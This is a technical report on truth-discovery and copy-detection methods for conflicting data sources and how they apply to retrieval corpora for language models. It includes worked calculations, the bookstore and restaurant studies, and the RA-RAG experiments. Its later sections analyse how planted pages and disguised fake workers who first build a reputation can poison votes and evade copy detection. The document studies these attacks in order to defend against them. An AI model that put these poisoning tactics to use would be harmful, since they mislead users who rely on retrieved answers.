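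To judge whether one source in a pair copied the other, the model multiplies the prior odds of copying by one of these factors for each object that both sources cover. Either source could be the copier, so the model does the calculation in both directions and averages the results if the two directions are equally likely beforehand. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to the relationship between the sources instead of to a claim.

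The formulas are sensitive to the accuracy estimate. If two sources share thirty true values and differ on none, the odds of copying are multiplied by about 237 when the suspected copier is estimated to be right 80% of the time, but by only 1.3 when the estimate is 99%. Someone who underestimated the accuracy of two excellent sources would conclude that one had copied the other.

They are also sensitive to the assumption that false values are equally likely. Some mistakes, such as an old address or a common misspelling, occur more often than others. In one extension of their model, Dong and colleagues replace 1/n with the probability that two mistaken sources happen to give the same false value. If half of all mistaken sources give the same outdated address, that probability is at least a quarter. A shared mistake then multiplies the odds in the example above by at most 16, rather than 400.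 Another extension accounts for how likely each value is to be true. A false value that many sources give tends to look fairly probable, so sharing it is weaker evidence of copying.

### A worked example with five sources

Both papers use a table like the one in the first section, but with different researchers. Source 1 (S1) is again always right, and S2 is independent. S4 copies S3 exactly, and S5 copies S3 with one change. MSR is Microsoft Research, and BEA was a software company.

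| Researcher | S1 (correct) | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS | MIT (right) |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc (wrong) |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR (right) |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | UW (wrong) |

Assume for now that the true values are known, so the accuracies are roughly 0.97 for S1, 0.6 for S2, 0.4 for S3 and S4, and 0.2 for S5. S1's accuracy is set below 1 because an accuracy of exactly 1 would give it infinite weight in the vote described below. Let n = 5 and c = 0.8, and start with even odds that any two sources are independent.

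S3 and S4 share two true values and three false ones. With an accuracy of 0.4, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 0.2 + 0.8/0.4 = 2.2, and each shared false value by 0.2 + 4/0.6 = 6.87. The two true values therefore multiply the odds by 2.2² = 4.84 and the three false values by 6.87³ ≈ 324, giving odds of about 1,570 to 1 in favour of copying.

| Pair | Shared true values | Shared false values | Differences | Odds of copying |
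|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 and S4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1,570 to 1 |
| S3 and S5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 130 to 1 |
| S1 and S2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 11 |

S1 and S2 agree on three researchers out of five, but all three values are true and the sources differ on the other two, so the probability of copying is under 9%. (Readers who check this against the worked example in *Data Fusion* should know that it states c = 0.2 but calculates with 0.8. With 0.2, the probability that S1 and S2 are independent would fall from 91% to 56%.)

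### Which source is the copier?

S3 and S4 give identical values, so the table can't show which came first. When two sources differ on some values, Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest looking for a clue by comparing the accuracy of the values a source shares with the accuracy of those it gives alone. A mediocre shop that copies part of its catalogue from an excellent one will be more accurate on the copied part than on the rest, while the excellent shop will be accurate throughout.

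This clue is weak when there are few objects. For S3 and S5, the formulas give a 55% probability that S3 copied from S5, when in fact S5 copied from S3. S5 made its own mistake about Stonebraker, so its accuracy is low on both the shared and the unshared values. S3 got Stonebraker right but did badly on the shared values, and this difference makes it look like the copier.

The error does little harm here, because the vote count uses the total probability of copying in either direction. It would matter more to anyone trying to trace a claim to its origin.

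### Discounting the copies

Having estimated who copied, the method counts the votes for each value one source at a time. The first source gets a full vote. Each later source gets the probability that it supplied the value independently of every source already counted:

I(S) = product over earlier sources S₀ of (1 − c × P(S and S₀ are linked by copying))

This copy discount leaves a copier with part of a vote, since it might have supplied this value itself.

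For Halevy, three sources list UW. S3 gets 1 vote, S4 gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.999, or 0.20, and S5 gets (1 − 0.8 × 0.992)², or 0.04, because it matches both of the others. UW's total is 1.24 votes. The two sources that list Google are probably independent, so they get 1 and 0.93, and Google has the higher total at 1.93. The method gets Dewitt's affiliation right for the same reason.

Carey's does not. BEA also gets 1.24 votes, discounted from three, while UCI and AT&T have one source each and get 1 vote each. BEA still wins because the two honest sources disagree with each other.

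Finding the right answer for Carey requires giving accurate sources more weight. A source gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1−A)/n. The ratio of the two is nA/(1−A), the same ratio that came to 23 for the 70%-accurate source in the first section. Taking the logarithm lets the method add evidence from different sources instead of multiplying it:

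vote weight = log(nA/(1−A))

With natural logarithms, S1 has a weight of 5.1, S2 has 2.0, S3 and S4 have 1.2 and S5 has 0.2. Even a source that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight, because there are five possible false values and it gives the true value more often than any one of them. The weight reaches zero when accuracy falls to 1/(n+1), the level of a random guess.

The full method multiplies each source's weight by its copy discount and adds up the results for each affiliation. UCI now gets 5.1, AT&T 2.0 and BEA 1.5. Converting the totals back to probabilities gives UCI about 92%, and the method now picks the correct affiliation for all five researchers.

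Because the true pattern of copying is uncertain, an exact count would have to consider every possible arrangement of who copied whom, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially. Dong and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time count is always between 1 and 1.5 times the exact count. In their example, with three sources and a 40% chance of copying between each pair, the one-at-a-time count is 2.14 votes and the exact count is 2.08.

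### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

All of this assumed that the true values were known, and they are what the method is supposed to find. Copying is hard to detect without knowing which shared values are false, but the truth is hard to find without knowing who copied, and accuracy depends on both. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a guess and improve it in rounds:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, and allow for each value being either true or false.
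2. Compute the probability of copying for every pair of sources.
3. Add up the discounted, weighted votes and turn them into a probability for each value.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle.

The researchers ran this on the affiliation table, starting every source at an accuracy of 0.8. The first round put the probability of copying between S1 and S2 at 0.87, because they share three values and nothing yet showed that those values were true. After that round, the estimated accuracy was 0.53 for S3, S4 and S5, and 0.52 for S1. S1 had the higher estimate from the second round on, and UCI overtook BEA in the fourth. By the eleventh and last round, the estimated accuracy was 0.97 for S1 and 0.21 for S5.

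Starting with a plain vote and adding the copy discount afterwards can make the error permanent. Suppose the first round took the most common value in each row as the truth. S3 and S4 would then appear to be right about everything. For a source with perfect accuracy, a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by exactly 1, so their perfect match would provide no evidence and the probability of copying would stay at 50%. S1 and S2 would share two apparent mistakes, MSR for Dewitt and Google for Halevy, which would raise their probability of copying to 81%. In the next count, UW would beat Google by about 2.3 votes to 1.4. Every further round would start with the honest sources discounted and the copiers trusted.

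Weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying has the same weakness. Sources that agree with the majority look accurate, so a group of copies raises its own weight. TruthFinder, an earlier method, damps all votes by a fixed factor to compensate, but on the affiliation table it still accepts every value that S3 gives. Dong and colleagues also simulated worlds in which 80% of the sources were copiers, and found that TruthFinder and an accuracy-only version of their own method did worse than a plain vote.

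The process doesn't always settle. Dong and colleagues prove that if every source has the same fixed accuracy, it stops after at most 2 × l × n₀ rounds, where l is the number of objects and n₀ is the largest number of different values given for any of them. The proof doesn't hold when accuracy varies. Choosing a different value as true can reverse the apparent direction of copying between two sources, which can make the first value look true again. The algorithm therefore stops when it detects that the answers are going back and forth. In their experiments it usually settled quickly if there were many more objects than sources, but they left the exact condition for settling as an open problem.

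### How well the method worked in simulations

In tests on simulated data, the experimenter knows which sources copied. In one set, Dong and colleagues created ten independent sources and nine copiers, all of which copied 80% of their values from the same source. Counting with the copy discount generally gave about the same results as if the copiers had not existed, while the plain vote did badly. When there were no copiers, the discount gave the same results as the plain vote, so false suspicions of copying did not change the outcome.

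Copy detection failed in one setting that Dong and colleagues tested, where independent sources were wrong 90% of the time. Those sources rarely agreed, so the copied value had slightly more support than any other, even after the copies were heavily discounted. The copiers then appeared more accurate, and their values gradually came to dominate the results. The failure disappeared when the researchers added more independent sources. Planted passages are effective in a similar situation, when there is little honest coverage, because discounting copies can't help if honest sources don't agree on an alternative.

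Most of the starting assumptions made little difference. Varying the prior probability of copying from 0.1 to 0.9 did not change the precision, which is the share of objects for which the method picks the true value. The assumed value of c, the probability that a copier copied any given value, mattered much more. In the world with nine copiers and an error rate of 50%, precision was 0.99 when the researchers set c correctly to 0.8, but dropped sharply when they set it to 0.2. When c is too low, the method treats most of a copier's values as independent and discounts them too little. Re-estimating c in each round largely fixed the problem.

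The model also assumes that a source's values for different objects are unrelated, that each pair of sources copies independently of the others, and that no sources copy in a circle. When the researchers deliberately violated these assumptions, precision did not change with 50 or more sources and changed by at most 0.02 with 25. Those tests covered violations of a kind that can happen by accident. In a separate simulation, sources that conspired to overturn a true value could succeed if they mixed enough values of their own with the copied ones.

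### The bookstore study

Dong and colleagues tried the method on real listings from AbeBooks.com, which gathers offers from online bookstores. The data included 24,364 listings from 877 stores, covering 1,263 computer-science books. The aim was to identify each book's authors. On average, a book had 19 listings and four different author lists, even after the researchers standardized the names. They checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the covers.

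| Method | Precision | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 0.71 | 0.2 seconds |
| Plain vote, with partial credit for similar values | 0.74 | 0.2 seconds |
| Accuracy weights only | 0.79 | 1.1 seconds |
| Copy discount only | 0.83 | 28 seconds |
| Copy discount and accuracy weights | 0.87 | 186 seconds |
| All three | 0.89 | 198 seconds |

Of the three improvements, the copy discount helped most on its own. But the table covers only 100 books, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.87 is four books and could easily be chance. A comparison across the whole collection is more convincing. The plain vote and the combination of copy discount and accuracy weights disagreed on 143 books. When the researchers looked up the correct authors, the combined method was right on 119 of these, the plain vote on 15, and neither on 9. This shows that the combination works on these listings, but not how much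 of the improvement comes from the discount and how much from the weights.

The study also shows that being copied often is not a sign of accuracy. The version with all three improvements identified ten bookstores that had each probably been copied by more than ten others. These stores had an average of 460 computer-science books each, compared with 28 for all stores. A plain vote among the ten had a precision of only 0.58. One of them, Caiman, had an estimated 17.5 copiers (when the direction of copying was unclear, each store in the pair counted as half a copier) and an estimated accuracy of 55%.

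The algorithm flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common as copying, but the researchers had no record of actual copying to check this against, so some of those pairs may be false alarms. The most common error in the plain vote's answers was a missing author, which occurred in 23 of the 100 books, and two stores can each leave out the same second author without copying. The study assumed 100 equally likely false values per book, which makes such a coincidence look far rarer than it probably is. The better precision shows that the discount helped find the right authors, but it is only indirect evidence that the algorithm identified the right copiers.

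Comparing every pair of sources is also slow. The 877 stores form about 384,000 pairs, and the algorithm has to reconsider them in every round. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) report that checking for copying can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower, and they look for ways to speed up the check.

### Using the times of updates

A single snapshot of the sources can't show whether a false value used to be true or was always a mistake. If three guides still list a restaurant that closed last month, each may be slow to update rather than copying another. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) addresses this by following each source over time.

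They use three measures of a source's quality. Coverage is the share of real changes that it picks up, exactness is high if it seldom introduces wrong values, and freshness is how soon it records a change. A source that always updates after another might be a copier or might just have low freshness. The model becomes more suspicious in three situations:

- Two sources each pick up only a modest share of all changes, but pick up largely the same ones at about the same time.
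- They make the same mistakes.
- One repeats the other's update after the real value has already changed again.

The third situation appears in an invented history of the affiliations. Halevy moved from UW to Google in 2005, and S5 recorded the move that year. In 2006 S3 changed its entry to UW, which was already out of date. In 2007 S5 replaced its correct entry with UW. A slow but independent source might never have recorded the move, but it would be unlikely to record it and then revert to UW.

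The researchers combine these clues in a hidden Markov model, which uses observations at each moment to infer an unseen condition that changes over time. Any two sources can be in one of five conditions: they are independent, or either one is a copier that may or may not be copying at that moment. The model assumes that a source that copied recently is likely to remain a copier, even if it copies only now and then. In the invented history, S5 copied from S3 in 2003 and 2007. The model gave a probability of about 1 that S5 was actively copying in each of those years and 0.02 in 2005, when S5 made its own updates.

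To test the method on real data, the researchers collected listings of Manhattan restaurants from 12 websites once a week from January to March 2009. They telephoned the 467 restaurants that at least one site had removed and found that 280 had closed. The method inferred copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites. The evidence that these inferences were right is circumstantial. FoodBuzz, one of the suspected copiers, wrote its addresses in many different styles and added some restaurants after they had closed.

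Accounting for copying made little difference. Of the restaurants the method classed as closed, 86% really were, up from 83% when it used only source quality. It detected 87% of the closed restaurants, down from 88%.

Update histories improved copier detection more clearly in simulations where each object could only exist or not exist. Detection from the latest snapshot alone had an average F-measure of 0.25, where 1 means no missed copiers and no false alarms. The model that used update histories correctly identified over 95% of copiers, as long as the sources picked up more than a fifth of all changes. Snapshots did badly partly because a yes/no object has only one false value. If a source is right 80% of the time, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 when there is one false value, compared with 400 when there are a hundred.

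### Chains of copying and shared originals

The 2009 model evaluates each pair of sources separately, so it can't distinguish between three ways that S3, S4 and S5 could have come to share the same mistakes: S5 copied from S4, which had copied from S3; S4 and S5 both copied directly from S3; or S5 took some of its values from S3 and some from S4.

The difference affects the vote count. In the affiliation example, S5's vote for UW shrank to 0.04 because the method discounted it once for matching S3 and again for matching S4. If S5 copied only from S3, the correct single discount would leave it 0.2 votes, and the total for UW would be 1.4 instead of 1.24. Google would still win, but in a large group of copiers the repeated discounts would almost erase any values that the members supplied independently.

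In *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (2010), Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues detect copying in two steps. They first estimate the probability and direction of copying for each pair of sources, then examine all the pairs together and keep only the direct copying links. The second step depends on getting the directions right, so they add new kinds of evidence to the first.

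One sign of copying is overlap in what the sources cover. Two shops that stock the same obscure books are more suspicious than two that stock the same bestsellers. Another sign is formatting. In an example from the paper, one source writes authors as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar". A third source uses the first style for one book and the second style for another, and repeats one error from each source. It probably copied from both, because an original source would be more likely to keep to one style. The method also accounts for copying in blocks, since a shop that copies a book's title tends to copy its authors too.

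Formatting can reveal copying even when every shared value is true. The 2009 formulas give little weight to shared true values, so they would largely miss a source that copied from a very accurate one.

On the AbeBooks data, the 2010 method found 465 pairs of stores with a probability of copying above one half. Some stores appeared to copy from as many as 17 others, and chains of copying were up to nine links long. If the original source isn't in the data, the method may wrongly identify two stores that copied it as having copied each other. This error would mislead someone tracing where the data came from, but it does less harm to vote counting because the two stores share an origin either way.

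### Correlations that don't come from copying

Copying is only one reason why sources depend on each other, and dependence can also make them disagree.

Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a film reviewer who dislikes a colleague's taste and reverses all of that colleague's ratings. In an ordinary average, the reversed ratings cancel out the colleague's without adding any independent opinion. The researchers expect the same behaviour in politics, where some sources choose a position because an opponent rejects it. The copying models don't cover this, and the 2010 paper explicitly does not count such a source as a copier.

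The direction of the dependence changes how much evidence agreement provides. Suppose two sources each support 80% of true yes/no claims and 20% of false ones. If they are independent, both support a true claim 64% of the time and a false one 4% of the time.

| How the two sources' errors are related | Both support a true claim | Both support a false claim | Odds from their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
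| Independent | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 |
| They tend to make the same errors | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 |
| They tend to make different errors | 61% | 1% | 61 to 1 |

Agreement between sources that usually make errors in different places is stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. For example, if two newspapers with opposite political loyalties report the same embarrassing fact, a shared bias is unlikely to explain the agreement. A method that only looks for copiers can reduce the weight it gives to agreement, but it cannot increase that weight in a case like this.

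Dependence between objects can also look like copying. Two science-fiction fans may give the same high ratings to every Star Wars film without having met. A formula that counts each film as a separate coincidence would produce strong evidence of copying, even though all the matching ratings come from one shared taste. The same can happen with political questions, where a person's answer to one predicts their answers to several others. Berti-Equille and colleagues list this among the problems any detection method must address, along with unobserved sources and specialists who are reliable on only one subject.

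## Do the assumptions behind copy detection hold in a retrieval corpus?

Dong and colleagues designed their copy-detection formulas for tabular data, in which every cell has a named source and a short value. A retrieval corpus contains prose passages, often with little record of who wrote them. The table compares what the method needs with what the bookstore listings supplied and what a corpus usually supplies.

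| What the method needs | Bookstore listings | Retrieval corpus | What a developer would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known source for every value | The marketplace names each store | A web address at best | A way to link addresses to publishers |
| Many objects covered by the same sources | 2,916 pairs of stores share at least ten books | Two planted pages may share one claim | A record of every publisher's claims across the corpus |
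| Values that either match or differ | Lists of authors, after cleaning | Sentences in varied wording | Software to extract claims and match paraphrases |
| Independent errors, spread over many false values | Partly true, since leaving out an author is a common error | Often only a few plausible wrong answers | Estimates of how common each wrong answer is |
| Sources that beat chance | True of most stores | False of a planted page on its target question | Accuracy estimates for each subject, checked against known answers |

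Better software could narrow some of these gaps, particularly the third. The second is harder to close because the attacker decides how many claims two planted pages share.

### Sources with only one claim

The designer of a retrieval system first has to choose what counts as a source. One party can be many sources if every web address counts as one. If a whole platform is a single source, a forum's honest posters and its fabricators share one accuracy score, and the forum has conflicting answers to the same question. Li and colleagues point out that most truth-discovery methods allow a source only one value per object. Some of the methods they survey divide a website into several sources by subject. A forum could then be rated reliable on cameras and unreliable on medicine, but there would be fewer claims for judging each smaller source.

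Even among the bookstores, less than 1% of pairs had at least ten books in common. Planted pages can overlap much less. If an attacker publishes five pages at five addresses to answer one question, they form ten pairs of sources, each with a single claim in common.

A source with one claim also has no separate record of accuracy. The method calculates a source's accuracy by averaging the probabilities of its values, so the accuracy of a one-claim source is the probability of that claim. Suppose three planted pages and two honest ones each publish one claim, and an early round gives the planted answer a probability of 0.9 and the honest answer 0.1. With 100 possible false values, the accuracy formula gives each planted page a vote weight of 6.8 and each honest page 2.4. The planted answer wins by 20.4 to 4.8 before any discount for copying, and the next round starts with an even wider gap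 between the two probabilities.

Sources with only one or two claims are common and, as Li and colleagues note, may supply most of the data. One method in their survey estimates a confidence interval for each source's reliability instead of a single figure. A new page with one claim would get a wide interval, so it would not look 90% reliable, whether or not it was honest.

Bulk copying is easier to detect than a targeted attack. The sites in the Pravda network repeatedly republish the same material, so two of them could share thousands of claims. A system that extracted those claims would have plenty of evidence about whether the two sites are copying. A targeted attack might be only three pages written to answer one question, which would give the system almost no evidence.

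### Turning passages into values

The basic model treats two values as the same only if they match exactly. Before it can compare "The museum opened in 1987" with "Its doors first admitted visitors in 1987", software has to find the claim in each passage, work out that both concern the same museum and event, and put the date into a standard form.

Values in text also come in different units and at different levels of detail. In an example from Li and colleagues, one source lists Mount Everest's height as 29,029 feet and another as 8,848 metres. Barack Obama's birthplace is Honolulu, but Hawaii and the USA are also correct. A model that allows only one true value per object would count two correct sources as disagreeing.

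Matching errors can make the evidence of copying look stronger or weaker than it is. If the software misses a paraphrase, the model counts it as a difference between the sources. In the previous section's example with 80% accuracy, each difference divided the odds of copying by five and a shared mistake multiplied them by about 400, so four missed matches are enough to cancel one recognised shared mistake. An attacker who rewords every claim could evade both a duplicate filter and the copy detector.

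The extraction software can also make honest sources look like copiers. Li and colleagues mention similar extraction rules as one reason sources' errors are correlated. In a retrieval system, a single language model would probably extract the claims from every passage. If it misread the same phrase on two honest pages, both would appear to have made the same unusual mistake, and the odds that one copied the other would rise 400-fold.

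### Few wrong answers, and sources that are wrong on purpose

Checks on knowledge entries often use yes/no questions, such as whether a passage supports the claim that a museum opened in 1992. Such a question has only one wrong answer, so a shared mistake is weak evidence of copying. A developer could keep more of the evidence by recording the year in each passage, not just whether the passage matches the proposed entry.

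Open-ended questions also have popular wrong answers. In the museum example used earlier, an honest page gave 1989, the year a new wing opened. Planted pages that gave 1989 would be less suspicious than pages that gave 1992, since honest sources make that mistake too, and they would gain the honest page's vote. The model can allow for popular errors only with an estimate of how common they are, and when only a handful of pages answer a question, there is hardly any data for that estimate.

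The model's requirement that sources beat chance looks easy to meet. Dong and colleagues call a source good if it is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. With 100 false values, being right slightly more than 1% of the time is enough. They could check 46 bookstores against more than ten book covers each, and these were right 54% of the time on average. (The algorithm's estimate was a little high, at 61%.)

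A planted page is always wrong on its target question, but its publisher may be right about everything else. Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about every object, which Li and colleagues call the source consistency assumption. This simplification is tolerable for an honest encyclopedia, but an attacker can violate it by publishing a hundred accurate pages and one false one, which gives the publisher an average accuracy of about 99%.

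### Copy detection depends on knowing what is false

Even with perfect claim extraction, a system can use shared mistakes as evidence of copying only if it knows they are mistakes. The figures in the next two tables were calculated for this report using Dong and colleagues' formulas. The calculation assumes two sources that are each right 80% of the time, 100 possible false values for each object, a copier that copies 80% of its values, and a 50% prior probability of copying.

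| What the two sources share | Odds of copying multiplied by | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, known to be false | 400 | 99.8% |
| One claim, with no view on whether it is true | 1.45 | 59.2% |
| One claim, treated as true | 1.2 | 54.5% |
| Ten claims, all treated as true | 6.2 | 86% |

"No view" means that the system considers all 101 possible values equally likely.

If planted copies win the first vote, the system treats their claim as true and calculates only a 54.5% probability that they are copies. It also treats the honest sources' answer as false, so two honest sources that give the correct answer appear to share a rare mistake, and the system calculates a 99.8% probability of copying between them.

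The copy discount described in the previous section turns these probabilities into votes. For three planted copies against two honest sources, the totals are:

| How the system treats the planted claim | Votes for the planted claim | Votes for the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be false | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| No view on either claim | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| True | 1.88 | 1.20 |

The true claim wins only if the system already has the correct answer, in which case it doesn't need to count votes. If the system treats the planted claim as true, the discount slightly increases that claim's lead, from 1.5 times as many votes as the true claim in a plain count to almost 1.6 times as many.

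The bookstore data avoided this circularity because the stores covered many books. When honest stores won the vote on some books, the copiers' mistakes on those books exposed them, which reduced their influence on the others. Pages that share only one claim provide no other claims that could expose copying.

Sharing more claims does not help the system tell planted copies from honest sources if it treats all the claims as true. An attacker could fill two planted pages with the same ten accurate facts, and the pair would have a copying probability of 86%. Two honest sources that gave the same ten correct answers would also score 86%, so no threshold could separate the two pairs. Raising the accuracy estimate for all four sources to 95% would lower both scores to 60%, so the pairs would still be indistinguishable.

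This comparison makes the method look a little worse than it is. Two independent sources that really were right only 80% of the time would usually differ on three or four claims out of ten. With six correct answers in common and four differences, the probability of copying falls below 1%. The method therefore mistakes independent sources for copiers mainly when those sources are very accurate or the facts are so well known that few sources get them wrong.

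*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested the circularity directly. Berti-Equille also helped develop the 2009 method. The experiment took 13 AI agents' answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC, a benchmark of school-level reasoning, and added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. A plain vote failed once the simulated agents were in the majority.

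Discounting agents that shared errors gave an accuracy of only about 46%. The group's answers determined which answers the method treated as correct, so its members seemed to share no errors. Discounting agents that often agreed, whether or not they were right, gave about 72%. Discounting agents that used the same underlying model gave about 86%, as long as the group did not hide this information.

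Measuring raw agreement avoids the circularity because it doesn't require deciding what is true. But it still requires sources that have answered many of the same questions, so it can't help with pages that share only one claim. It also penalises sources that agree because they are right. Berti-Equille found that discounting usually reduced accuracy on ARC when the largest related group of agents was also the most accurate. Two statistics that can be calculated without labelled answers both failed to reliably distinguish groups that deserved a discount from those that didn't.

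### Honest sources that share an outdated document

Suppose a manufacturer's 2021 manual gives a shelf's maximum load as 50 kg, and a 2024 revision lowers it to 40 kg. Three shops copied the figure from the old manual and still list 50 kg. If a system treats 40 kg as correct and has no estimate of how common the old figure is, it gives each pair of shops a copying probability of 99.8%, the same as for a pair of planted pages.

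The shops are dependent. Dong and colleagues define copying to include two sources that take the same data from a third, directly or through intermediaries, so it is right to give the three pages little more than one vote between them. But a high probability of copying does not prove an attack, and it would be a mistake to remove three honest shops from the corpus because of it.

Dates can help distinguish the two cases. A page from 2022 gave the correct load when its author wrote it. If a page first appeared in 2025 with the old figure, its author might have been careless or malicious. However, many corpora keep only the latest version of each page, and an attacker can put a false date on a page. A record of when the system first collected each page would be harder to falsify.

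The operator's response should depend on the cause. For an outdated manual, the remedy is to add the new edition and mark the old figure as superseded. Deleting the shops' pages instead would leave the old manual in the corpus, where it could mislead someone else. For planted pages, the operator would also want to examine other claims from the same publisher.

Honest copying creates a further difficulty because many publishers copy only some of their material. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a political site that copies its presidential coverage but does its own local reporting. The basic model assigns one copying probability to each pair of sources. If the site almost certainly copied from a news agency and the assumed copying rate is 80%, the model reduces the site's vote to about 0.2 whenever the two agree, even on a local story that the site's own reporters confirmed.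 Estimating the copying rate separately for each subject would be fairer, but each estimate would be based on fewer shared claims.

### Attackers who earn a good reputation first

Researchers have studied deliberate attacks on truth discovery mainly in crowdsourcing and crowdsensing. In crowdsourcing, a platform asks many workers to label the same items. In crowdsensing, people use their phones to report what they observe. An attacker can take part in either through several fake accounts.

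A method that estimates reliability soon gives a low weight to accounts that always contradict everyone else, so they have little effect. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore designed fake workers that sometimes behave honestly. The attack targets the Dawid-Skene model, a widely used method that estimates each worker's accuracy and each item's correct label together. The fake workers agree with the honest ones on items where they are unlikely to change the result. This raises their estimated accuracy and gives them more influence over items where the honest workers are divided.

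To choose the fake labels, the attack repeatedly runs the Dawid-Skene model with a trial set and adjusts that set to increase both the number of changed results and the fake workers' estimated accuracy. In the main experiments, the attacker knew every honest label and the platform's method.

In one dataset, 64 workers judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were fake, the attack changed nearly half of the results, while random answers and constant disagreement had only a marginal effect. Two fake workers who each supplied 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, changed more than 10% of the results. These figures include every changed result, so some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

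By contrast, the attack changed no more than about 2% of the results on a dataset of 1,000 tweets with 20 honest labels each. The photographs had about eight labels each, but the number of labels can't be the only explanation, because a third dataset with only three per item was also less vulnerable than the photographs. Judging whether a smile is genuine is probably a harder task, on which honest workers often disagree. This fits the retrieval experiments described earlier, in which planted passages did much less damage when many honest passages gave the same answer.

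In all three datasets, the disguised workers had high estimated accuracy compared with the honest ones. An operator would not have found them by looking for low scores, and would have helped the attack by giving more weight to high scores.

*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for a different truth-discovery method, CRH, which gives more weight to workers whose reports are close to the combined answer. Thirty phone users answered multiple-choice trivia questions from a set of 19. To change 20% of the results, the disguised attack needed less than 12% of the workers to be fake (roughly four accounts), compared with about 21% (roughly eight) when fake workers always chose the runner-up answer. The experiment was small, since 20% of 19 questions is about four.

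Later work extended these attacks to numerical data. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used a dataset in which 38 workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, or about four fake accounts, the average error under CRH rose to 93.69. The paper defines the error that the attack maximises as a squared distance. If the reported figure is also a squared distance, it corresponds to a typical shift of only about 10 points.

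They also propose two defences and report that these substantially reduced the errors. One removes workers with unusually large influence on the result. The other divides the workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages, so a few corrupted groups cannot move the result far. A retrieval system could use the median for dates and quantities, but not for names or explanations. The median also fails if three of five passages are planted with the same number, because it will be that number.

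Another defence, in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, looks for cooperating attackers by measuring how pairs of workers' responses vary together. Like copy detection, it relies on workers who have answered many of the same questions. Honest workers in the smile dataset supplied an average of 277 labels each, whereas a planted page may make only one relevant claim.

The disguise would carry over easily to a retrieval corpus. A site could publish accurate articles for months, or copy them from an encyclopedia, before adding a false one. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes the same tactic as a way to escape methods that estimate workers' reliability. Most experiments in the two 2018 studies assigned the fake workers' items at random, but a web publisher has the advantage of choosing a question that few honest pages answer. The assumption that the attacker knows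 the honest answers is also realistic on the open web, where anyone can read them, though less so for a company's private documents.

A system could weight publishers by their record on earlier questions. *RDPP-TD* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this in crowdsensing by combining each worker's reputation with a weight based on the current round of data. A planted page at a new address would have no reputation, so the system would need a default weight for unknown publishers. A low default would reduce the influence of planted pages, but also that of honest newcomers, which may be the only sources on a recent event. It would also give an attacker a reason to build a reputation before planting anything false.

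## What happened when source weighting and copy discounting were tried on language models?

Researchers have tried both parts of truth discovery, source weighting and copy discounting, on language models, but mostly in separate experiments. One retrieval system rates its sources by how often they agree, but doesn't check for copying. The most thorough test of copy discounting had AI agents answer exam questions and included no planted documents.

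### Weighting each source by its record

Hwang, Park and colleagues built RA-RAG, a retrieval system they describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024). It searches each source separately, takes the three most relevant passages from it and has a language model answer from those passages alone. A website with fifty pages repeating a claim therefore gets only one vote, so an attacker needs several sources.

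The system rates its sources in advance, using fact-checking questions written from the sources' own documents:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Answer each question from each source, and take a weighted vote to choose the winning answer.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions it couldn't answer.
4. Convert each reliability w into a weight, Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

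With nine sources, a reliability of 90% gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 10% gives −0.1, which is practically no vote.

To answer a question, RA-RAG goes through its sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote among those four. In a test with 1,000 sources, this reduced calls to the reader from 1,000 to about nine per question, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

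A filter discards answers that the retrieved passages don't support. Without it, a source could get credit for an answer the model had learned in training. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant passages, it still answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and the filter reduced this to 4%.

### Adversaries that don't cooperate

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. For each question, a language model wrote paraphrased passages containing the right answer and others for each of nine wrong answers. Each source had a 60% chance of covering a given question. In the harshest test, reliable sources were right 90% of the time and "adversaries" 10%. The system rated the sources on 200 questions, and the researchers measured accuracy on 1,400 others.

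The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with nine sources. The plain vote also gives each source one vote, but ignores reliability.

| Adversaries among nine sources | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| Three | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| Five | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Seven | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

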